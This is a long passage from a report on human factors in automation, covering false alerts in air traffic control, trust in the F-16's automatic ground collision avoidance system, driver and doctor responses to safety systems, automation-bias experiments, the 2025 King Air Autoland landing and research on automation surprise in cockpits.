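Air traffic control ought to be a good place to find a cry-wolf effect, because many of its alerts are unnecessary. Controllers' screens show a conflict alert when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of these alerts were unnecessary in en route control, which handles aircraft between airports. Their estimate was 91% for warnings that an aircraft was too low.

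Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks around 495 real-world conflict alerts and found that 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. Their companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports that aircraft didn't get too close together more often at centres with more false alerts.

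The likely reason is that controllers don't depend on the alert to find out about a conflict. They watch the same aircraft on radar and know which instructions they have given. In many cases they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, likewise found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, often because the situation had already been resolved. A controller is usually right to ignore such an alert, but the experience gives no reason to ignore an alert about a conflict the controller doesn't already know about.

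The results were less reassuring for conflicts that were hard to visualise, where controllers relied on the system more but complied with its alerts less. That makes sense if compliance depends on being able to confirm the alert, but these are also the conflicts in which controllers most need help. Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the alert software substantially but suggested that it could help more with these conflicts.

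The study covered only five centres, so it could have missed a modest cry-wolf effect, and its results may not apply everywhere. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African upper airspace, warns that controllers may start to disregard alerts if frequent false ones sound the same as other alarms. People facing an automatic override are also in a weaker position than these controllers, because they often learn of the supposed danger only when the machine acts.

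### A system that waits for the pilot

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes full control of the aircraft, so pilots must accept a stronger intervention than an alert. It exists because pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, for example after losing consciousness in a hard turn or their sense of which way is up.

The software locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

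Earlier systems only issued warnings, and Niedober, Ho and colleagues explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that pilots turned them off because so many were nuisance warnings. Pilots also had to recognise the warning and fly the right manoeuvre, which an unconscious pilot can't do. A US defence safety council concluded in 2005–06 that many warning systems had been added but the rate of the crashes they were meant to prevent hadn't changed.

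The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their goals for the system. It must first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then prevent a crash. This order makes sense because pilots may switch off a system that gets in their way, and it can't prevent crashes when it is off.

In 1997, researchers ran flight tests to find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. The pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort, and then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Previous designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the tests showed that time was a better measure. Pilots would accept an automatic recovery only if it began within about 1.5 seconds of the last moment when a hard pull-up could still clear the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers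 about 310 metres in that time.

That leaves the software very little room for error, because the 1.5 seconds has to cover inaccuracies in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted recovery. Air Combat Command reported that in tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were typical and independent of each other, the true failure rate was probably below about 0.2%.

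Waiting also gives the system better evidence that the pilot needs help, since a pilot who is conscious and can see the ground will normally have pulled up by this point.

### How pilots came to trust it

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS. They cared most that it avoided false alarms, but it also helped that they had seen it work repeatedly and that it flew the same wings-level pull-up they had learned in training. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as a crash approaches and meet when the system takes over, so the manoeuvre isn't a surprise.

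In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked test pilots to mark on a graph how their trust in the automated system compared with what it could do. The 11 who completed the graph tended to trust the system too little at first. With experience, their trust rose until it almost matched the system's abilities. The pilots described their remaining scepticism as a healthy part of their training.

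Pilots had also learned about the system from other people. Some trusted it more before flying with it because they thought highly of the engineers. Others had heard that it had failed in a crash, but the aircraft that crashed didn't have it. Users have few chances to correct a rumour like this when an override rarely activates.

A good record can also encourage people to take more risks. Three of the 15 pilots said having the system would change how they flew, and one said he had been more comfortable flying lower with it. Some pilots valued the arrowheads because they gave them a chance to pull up before the system did, while others worried that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Several thought the system would help their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves, which could be a reason to switch it off.

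Test pilots aren't typical users, and these had worked with the system for a median of two and a half years. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too positive. Later research therefore turned to operational pilots, who began flying with the system in September 2014. An online survey of 142 of them found that trust depended on the pilot, what the pilot had learned about the system, and the situation. Only about 12% had experienced an activation, so the rest must have formed their opinions from training, other people's stories, and flights on which the system did nothing.

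*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that, in the study's first year, F-16 pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS about as much as it deserved. News of lives saved increased their trust, and they tended to blame faults on the hardware. Pilots also reported that an activation didn't hurt a pilot's reputation. This matters because Koltai and colleagues heard that some decision-makers in the profession still believed that good pilots don't crash.

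The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* puts the total at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Lockheed, which helped develop the system, describes a student pilot who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft level and began to pull up, and the student woke in time to pull harder.

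The count is good evidence that Auto GCAS saves lives but weaker evidence that pilots willingly yield to it. An unconscious pilot can't resist, so in a case like the student's, the important decision was to leave the system on before the flight. A disoriented pilot, by contrast, may be awake, wrongly convinced that the aircraft is flying safely, and able to override the system. The count also excludes false activations and flights on which a pilot had turned the system off.

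### Systems that people cancel or switch off

Lane keeping is much harder to make this unobtrusive. Auto GCAS may never activate during a pilot's career, but a lane-keeping system can steer the car back into its lane several times in one trip, sometimes because it has misread faded markings or roadworks.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, has checked the settings of cars that owners brought to dealerships for service. In 2016, lane-departure systems were on in only 51% of the cars that had them, while systems that warn of a crash ahead or brake to prevent one were on in 93%. In a more recent check, the figure for lane systems was 87%. Better design may explain much of the increase, but newer systems can also be harder to turn off, and drivers may have got used to them.

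These figures don't show whether the drivers who switched off lane keeping were right to do so. Steering against a mistaken nudge corrects that one error, but turning the system off because of it also removes its help if the driver later falls asleep at the wheel. Switching off can still be sensible if a particular car is wrong most of the time on the roads its owner uses, but one irritating drive isn't enough to establish that.

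Intelligent speed assistance, which all new cars in the European Union have had to include since July 2024, either warns drivers who exceed the speed limit or reduces the car's power. The law lets drivers override the system and turn it off, but it comes back on each time the car starts. This limits how long one bad experience can affect the driver's safety, though drivers in areas where the car often misreads the limit have to turn it off on every trip.

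Drivers may also resist because they want to speed, even when the system has the limit right, and making it more accurate wouldn't solve that problem. In British trials of a version that drivers could override, Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten of the University of Leeds found that people tended to override it on the roads where they perhaps needed it most.

Studies of doctors provide the best evidence on whether people are right to resist. When a doctor orders a medicine, hospital software may interrupt with an alert about an allergy, a dangerous drug combination or too high a dose. The doctor can usually dismiss the alert, so it is closer to advice than to a full override. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

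Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) had reviewers judge whether doctors treating outpatients were right to dismiss alerts. The doctors dismissed about 53% of alerts, and the reviewers judged about 53% of the dismissals in the sample appropriate. Roughly a quarter of all alerts therefore led to a dismissal that the reviewers considered a mistake.

Doctors dismissed allergy alerts and alerts about patients with poor kidney function at similar rates (77% and 78%), but the reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy dismissals and only 12% of the kidney ones. Many recorded allergies are old, mild or mistaken, so doctors have good reason to dismiss those alerts. They may have carried the habit over to kidney alerts, although Nanji's figures can't show that.

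In intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) found that about 82% of dismissals of drug alerts were appropriate. Inappropriate dismissals were followed by actual or potential harm from a drug about six times as often as appropriate ones. A hospital that simply tried to reduce its dismissal rate would mostly press doctors to change correct decisions. It would do better to remove the allergy alerts that doctors rightly ignore and find out why they dismiss the kidney alerts.

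## Why people yield to machines that are wrong or outside their limits

When people yield to a machine that is wrong, it is often because they never check the evidence against it. Others see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. In one experiment, students carried out about two-thirds of an automated aid's wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments on the same screen were always right. Most of this research concerns machines that give advice, so only part of it applies to machines that act by themselves.

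### Not looking, or seeing and following anyway

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes require. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes two errors that can follow. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though other evidence contradicts it.

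These labels do not identify the cause. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning may never have looked at the engine gauges, or may have read them and decided to trust the computer instead. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first case weak automation bias and compare it to complacency and negligence. They call the second strong automation bias, in which a person treats the machine as a higher authority than their own evidence. In an intermediate case, a person looks directly at the right gauge but does not take in what it shows.

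Neither label applies unless the person could have checked the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. By the same reasoning, a driver isn't biased if a false braking ends before they have time to look at the road.

This makes real cases hard to classify. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. Their deference looks like the strong form, but time pressure may explain it better if they had very little time to decide.

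### Attention as the common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks can't watch everything, so they check a machine less when it is nearly always right and seems to need watching least. Because the machine rarely fails, nothing bad happens, and the habit grows stronger. A failure would weaken the habit only if the person noticed it, which requires checking.

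Failing to check the machine can lead to errors of omission or commission, depending on how the machine fails. The person misses a problem if the machine gives no warning of it, and may carry out a wrong instruction if the machine gives one.

A 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh supports this account. Participants steered with a joystick, managed fuel and supervised an automated system that monitored engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, so the gauges weren't too hard to read.

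Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that the problem affects experts too, and that simple practice doesn't solve it. Competing tasks can't be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found automation bias among people with a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace with a computer's help.

### What an imperfect aid gains and costs

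Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the experiment with the wrong instructions and published it in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone.

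Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told students that the aid could make both kinds of error and that their other instruments were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events** | 83.0 | 71.9 |
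| **Missed events, of the 6 the aid didn't announce** | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| **Wrong instructions followed, of 6** | 3.9 | none given |
| **Correct responses to all 100 events** | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), results like these should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

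But the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the students without it on the ordinary events, and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If those rates held, the aid would remain useful until it failed in about 20% of events. It actually failed in 12%. The 20% figure is only a rough guide, because students would probably have behaved differently with a worse aid. It also counts every mistake equally, and in a real cockpit one missed fire could outweigh hundreds of correct button presses.

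Someone who always followed the aid would have got 88 events right, almost exactly the students' average. The students caught more than half of the events the aid missed and rejected about a third of its wrong instructions, but they also mishandled some ordinary events on which its instructions were right.

On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Overtrust, in Lee and See's sense, would suggest an overestimate. But students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring did make more errors of both kinds. Apparently, people can know that a machine makes mistakes and still leave the monitoring to it.

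In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors as 48 students working alone, though the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which gave them a reason to look away. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no clear effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining the two errors beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it didn't reduce omissions.

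### Did they miss the evidence or dismiss it?

Skitka then tested whether people who follow a wrong instruction dismiss the contrary evidence or never look at it. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

The students generally followed the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.01. Another 130 students averaged −0.01 and 0.04 in similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant. Skitka concludes that students in the flight task probably followed wrong instructions because they hadn't checked the instruments.

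That inference is reasonable but indirect. The students in these scenarios had percentages in front of them and no other task. People who weigh two numbers sensibly on paper might still dismiss a gauge they glimpse while busy.

The scenarios also showed a preference for action. In the nuclear version, students tended to shut down the reactor if either the computer or the gauges indicated that they should. In the flight task, the aid usually recommended acting when the gauges implied doing nothing, so some commission errors may reflect this preference. It is unclear how the preference would affect people during an automatic takeover, when the machine is already acting and the person has to act to stop it.

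Professional pilots make these errors too. In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator in which a false message warned of an engine fire. No other instrument showed signs of one, but every pilot who got the message shut down the engine. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that hadn't been there. They may have expected signs of fire and so thought they saw them, rather than ignoring or overruling the gauges. The false memories could also have formed later.

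Shutting down the engine was also less foolish than it sounds. An airliner can fly on one engine, but an engine fire can destroy the aircraft, so it makes sense to yield on fairly weak evidence. This defence is weakened by the pilots' earlier statements that such a message wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that idling the engine would be safer.

The pilots' deference in an earlier experiment, by Mosier and other colleagues in 1992, is harder to defend in this way because following the machine's advice would have made a real fire worse. An automated checklist told them to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire, and 75% did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine. The automation seems to have added a great deal of error, but some pilots picked the wrong engine without it.

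The two routes may also have different causes. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and others found that when all the data was easy to see, a belief in computers' superior judgement strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice. When people had to look for the data, the belief mattered much less, and attention and effort mattered more. If so, lowering people's trust would help mainly when the data is easy to see. A pilot who is too busy to check a gauge needs more time or a better display.

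### Following a robot through smoke

In a 2016 study, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested deference to a robot in what looked like a real emergency. The robot led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room, taking an obvious detour with half of them. While the volunteers worked there, the experimenters released artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. Outside the room, the robot pointed to a back exit that the volunteers hadn't used. All 26 followed the robot, although they could have left the way they came in.

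This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it seems. A robot that takes a detour on the way to a meeting won't necessarily point to the wrong exit in a fire, and the back exit was a plausible way out. The robot also had a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, so people may have assumed it was part of the building's safety system.

In a smaller but more worrying follow-up, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. Two tried to go in, two stayed beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, and two left by the way they had come. Six people are too few to estimate how common each response is.

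In the same group's earlier on-screen simulations, people tended to stop following a robot after it made a mistake. Smoke and an alarm seem to have changed that, which is one reason to be careful with Skitka's paper scenarios.

### Wrong advice in the clinic

In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 45% for very experienced ones.

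In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half of them, the experimenters had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 24 points.

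The comparison group in that trial had correct AI advice, so the doctors with wrong recommendations may have scored lower because the errors misled them or because they lacked the correct answers that helped the others. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

Another 2025 study, by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, comes closer to doing this. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgement in 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

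The 7% is far below what Dratsch's results might suggest, perhaps partly because of when people saw the machine's answer. The pathologists had already committed to their own answer by then, as had the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, who also usually kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image. Overrides are more like the radiologists' situation, because the machine usually acts before the person has formed a view.

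People don't always defer, even when checking is difficult. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025) describes a 2011 Kentucky law that made judges consult a risk-assessment tool before deciding whether to detain defendants until trial. If judges had followed the tool, they would have released about 90% of defendants without a money bond, but they did so in less than a third of cases. One likely reason is that many judges believed their own assessments were more accurate.

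Weggemans also tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning computer reported five American missiles in September 1983 and rated the report highly reliable. He told his superiors, correctly, that it was a malfunction. He later called his decision a 50–50 guess. Under the threshold rule, a person facing even odds should risk the less harmful mistake, and a false report of an attack could have started a nuclear war.

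### How far these findings apply to overrides

Evidence that a machine is wrong is even easier to ignore when the machine acts by itself. Skitka's students had to press a button to carry out a wrong instruction, but a driver whose car brakes for a shadow yields by doing nothing. A driver who doesn't check will therefore always yield. Studies of automated advice probably understate how often people yield because they haven't checked.

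On the other hand, a sudden override is hard to miss. Hard braking makes most drivers look at the road, while a message in the corner of a screen may not make anyone look at the gauges. Over-reliance also can't explain why drivers reflexively resist automatic steering in the first second.

Deference may matter more before the machine acts. A driver who has stopped watching the road because the car has always braked in time is like the students who missed unannounced events. If the car then fails to brake, there is no override to judge, and the driver may not know anything is wrong.

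A false resolution advisory (RA) is the closest match to a wrong instruction, because the pilot usually has to carry it out. But the students' 65% is not a valid estimate for pilots, who often respond weakly even to justified RAs. Pilots are also required to comply with RAs, whereas the students were instructed which source to believe in a conflict.

### The dispute over "complacency"

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that "complacency" renames an outcome without identifying the process behind it. An investigator finds that a crew missed a failure, says they were complacent, and then cites the missed failure as evidence. No evidence could prove this explanation wrong, and it can fit almost any accident.

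Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you). They argued that many experiments support these concepts, that researchers can measure them separately from the outcome, and that they lead to predictions that could be proved false. The 1993 experiment fits this defence. If people miss failures because other tasks compete for their attention, they should catch more when those tasks are removed, and in the experiment they did.

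This answers the objection for experiments better than for accident reports. An experimenter can remove a task or change a machine's reliability, while an investigator usually has only one crew to study and already knows how the flight ended. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone who divides their attention as well as possible will still miss some failures. The psychologist Neville Moray therefore argued that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would.

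In a 2008 experiment, Manzey and colleagues had engineering students diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. They compared the readings each student checked with the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnosis. Students tended to check too little, but only a minority followed the aid when it was wrong. Complacency was therefore distinct from the mistake of following wrong advice, since it appeared even in students who didn't make that mistake.

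The label still influences the remedy. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can hide the real causes and lead to fixes that don't work. In their view, organisations favour training and new procedures, which address only some of those causes. For example, a crew that missed a gauge because it was behind them needs a different fix from a crew that saw the gauge and didn't believe it.

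### The pilots who left Autoland on

The King Air landing of 20 December 2025 shows how hard it can be to identify over-reliance. The two conscious pilots left Garmin's Autoland in control, although Garmin had designed it for incapacitated crews.

The Air Current gives the fullest account. The plane was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, with no passengers, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. Emergency Descent Mode started an automatic descent, and its continued use apparently triggered Autoland, which flew the plane to an airport near Denver while announcing "pilot incapacitation" over the radio.

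The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots had left Autoland on because of "the complexity of the specific situation". It said they wanted to use every available tool and avoid adding variables to an unpredictable emergency, and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the company's chief executive called this "conservative judgment". The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account.

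Garmin and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not planned for this. Airliners' automatic landing systems have two or three copies of important equipment, and regulators expect no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Garmin argued that an emergency system didn't need to meet all those requirements, because a plane whose pilots are incapacitated has little chance without it. The FAA generally agreed. Garmin hasn't said which requirements the FAA relaxed.

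That argument depends on who would otherwise be flying. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system crashes in 1 of every 1,000 landings, a conscious crew would crash in 1 of every 10,000, and an incapacitated crew would always crash. For a crew certain to stay conscious, the system is ten times as dangerous as landing by hand. But leaving it on is safer if there is more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that both pilots will pass out. After a sudden loss of pressure, pilots could reasonably put the risk above that. If they stay awake, they may also catch some of the system's failures, which lowers the risk of passing out at which leaving it on becomes safer.

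Supervising Autoland was harder than it should have been. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio said that the crew would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The system also can't abandon a landing and climb away for another attempt, so if a vehicle had been on the runway, the pilots would have had to notice it and take over close to the ground.

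The FAA-approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may also activate it. The operator cited a different rule, which lets the pilot in command deviate from any regulation as far as an emergency requires. The FAA said it was investigating and that its findings might lead to changes in training and procedures.

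A reader commenting on Ryan's article argues that the pilots relied too much on Autoland. The commenter says that it held the plane at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while crossing the mountains without cabin pressure, and that conscious pilots could have turned west towards lower ground and descended almost immediately. The commenter gives no source, but if these details are right, the pilots let Autoland prolong the danger that had triggered it. The commenter also suggests that fear may have left the pilots less able to act than their employer said.

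The pilots might not have lost Autoland's protection by cancelling it, since they could have restarted it and it can also activate by itself. This weakens the argument for leaving it on but doesn't refute it. A pilot short of oxygen can make poor decisions long before passing out, and may keep moving the controls, so the system could fail to detect that it was needed.

Based on what is publicly known, leaving Autoland on was a defensible choice when the cabin lost pressure. If the oxygen masks were working and both pilots could think clearly, that choice became harder to defend as the flight went on. How well they could judge whether to leave it on depended partly on what they knew about the system, and the flight manual doesn't mention that Autoland can't go around. The Air Current could not establish whether any operator had formal training for pilots who remain conscious while Autoland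 flies.

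## What automation surprise is and how often it happens

An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Dutch airline pilots report about three a year each, and about nine in ten of these never put the aircraft in an undesired state. Pilots often leave the automation running while they work out what it is doing, so they can end up deferring to it without having decided to. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the automation is right, and a pilot's surprise is only weak evidence of whether it is.

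### From "What is it doing now?" to a theory

In the 1980s, airlines began flying aircraft with screens in place of many dials and a flight management system, a computer that stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. Earl Wiener of the University of Miami spent three years studying crews at two US airlines who flew one of these aircraft, the Boeing 757. His *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) found that the pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener wrote that the equipment was highly reliable but created opportunities for new and more serious errors.

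The problem became known through the questions pilots asked about it. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) extended Wiener's list of these questions, which includes "What is it doing now?", "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) had already used the problem's name as the title of a handbook chapter, *Automation surprises*.

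After an accident, people tended to blame either the pilots or too much automation. Woods and Sarter offered a third explanation, that coordination between the crew and the machine had broken down. On this view, an aircraft can go somewhere nobody wanted it to go even when the crew is competent and the machine works as designed.

### How a surprise develops

Many surprises involve modes, the different ways an automated system can control the same thing. In vertical speed mode, for example, an autopilot holds the rate of climb the pilot selected, even if the aircraft gradually loses airspeed. Mode confusion means mistaking which mode the system is in, or misunderstanding what its current mode will do.

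Automation surprise starts when the machine's state stops matching what the crew thinks it is. This can happen because a pilot enters the wrong value or selects the wrong mode, or because the machine changes mode by itself. For example, if the aircraft can't stay on a planned descent path, the autopilot may switch to a mode that holds the speed instead.

The crew may not notice the change, because often only a short label on a display shows it. After an accident at Nagoya in Japan, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (1996), studied the problem and found that labels didn't stand out enough, mode names differed between aircraft, and crews had a growing number of modes to remember. A crew that misses the change will keep its earlier expectations of what the aircraft will do.

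According to Woods and Sarter, crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. The aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down, or climbs through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then the crew has less time to recover. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute that fails to level off will be 250 feet too high after ten seconds, a quarter of the usual vertical separation from the next aircraft.

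The crew now have to correct the flight path and find out what went wrong, and both tasks take attention. Woods and Sarter write that the worse a situation gets, the more monitoring and communication it generally requires. A machine that is hard to query or reprogram therefore adds the most work when people have the least time for it.

They argue that surprises are most likely when the machine acts without an immediate command, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing or will do next. Automated safety overrides nearly always meet the first condition. They often also meet the second, since many people rarely or never experience an override. Designers have the most control over the third condition, feedback. For example, arrowheads on an F-16's display warn the pilot of an automatic pull-up.

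In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, the psychologist Robert Mauro identifies two main causes: inadequate understanding of the automation and inadequate information about its current state. He argues that they need different remedies. A more visible label would help a pilot who hadn't noticed a mode change, but not one who read the label without knowing what the mode did.

Understanding the automation well doesn't always prevent surprise. One Dutch pilot said that programming a new approach while already flying one can make the aircraft turn back towards the start of the approach. The pilot knew why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

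### Surprise and startle

Surprise is a response to an event that doesn't fit what a person expected and that they can't immediately explain. Startle is a physical and emotional response to something sudden and intense. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, explain that the startle reflex typically comes within 100 milliseconds. The eyes blink, the elbows bend and the fingers close. If the threat persists, a stress response follows, and heartbeat and breathing speed up.

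Thunder can startle a pilot who knew storms were nearby, while a descent that quietly fails to begin can surprise a pilot without startling them. Hard automatic braking on an empty road is likely to both startle and surprise the driver.

The distinction between startle and surprise matters because they can interfere with a response in different ways. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a model of how the two affect pilots. A surprised person has to replace their current understanding of the situation, or "frame", with one that fits. Landman and colleagues' *Keep Calm and Reframe* warns that stress can severely impair this process, and that even a minor surprise can produce responses guided by reflex instead of analysis. According to *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*, people under stress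 may also concentrate on confirming the wrong frame instead of looking for new information.

Startle might help explain why drivers grip the wheel when a car suddenly steers itself, since it closes the fingers and bends the elbows, which is roughly what gripping involves. But the timing doesn't quite fit, because drivers in the steering experiment described earlier damped the wheel's movement between 200 and 600 milliseconds, later than a typical startle reflex. Another reflex, or the start of a deliberate response, may account for much of the damping.

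Chen and colleagues tried to measure the effects of startle and surprise separately. They had 26 professional pilots fly a light twin-engined aircraft in a moving simulator, alone, through eight scenarios. During each one, the pilots also heard a series of numbers and had to click a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Slower clicks suggested that the pilot had less attention to spare. After each scenario, the pilots rated how much the main event had startled and surprised them. Five of the eight scenarios show the pattern:

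| Event | Startle (1–5) | Surprise (1–5) | Slower than on the runway by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal take-off** | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 s |
| **Lightning strike** | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 s |
| **Main flight display goes black** | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 s |
| **False stall warning** | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 s |
| **Engine failure** | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 s |

After allowing for differences between pilots and scenarios, Chen and colleagues found that pilots responded about 0.05 seconds slower for each extra point of startle. Going from no startle to the maximum would add about 0.2 seconds. Surprise had no clear effect of its own on response time, and neither clearly affected how many answers pilots got right.

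These results don't show that surprise is harmless. Across the eight scenarios, the more surprising ones did slow pilots more, but they also tended to be more startling, and eight scenarios are too few to separate the two effects. The clicking task measured spare attention, not how long pilots took to understand what had happened or whether they understood it correctly. Pilots also expect something to go wrong in a simulator.

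Having to correct the aircraft's flight seemed to slow pilots more than either startle or surprise did. The engine failure, which required immediate corrections at the controls, slowed them most. The false stall warning was the most surprising event, and it slowed pilots more than lightning did even though it required no correction. Chen and colleagues suggest that the alarm's continuing noise may have been responsible. If so, a false warning can take up a pilot's attention even when the pilot doesn't intend to act on it.

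Other recent evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite two laboratory studies from 2025. One had results broadly similar to theirs. In the other, startle did not impair performance and slightly improved it when the task was demanding. They suggest that people can compensate for being startled when nothing threatens them, which may not be true in an aircraft.

### How often it happens

The best-known estimate of how often automation surprise happens comes from a survey of 200 pilots by Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts, who recruited them through the Dutch pilots' union, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. They asked the pilots to describe the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) reports that 180 pilots described an event and that the estimated rate was about three events per pilot per year.

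About 10% of the events led to an undesired aircraft state, such as the wrong speed or altitude. Only one damaged the aircraft. De Boer and Dekker expect that about once every three years, each pilot will have a surprise serious enough to report.

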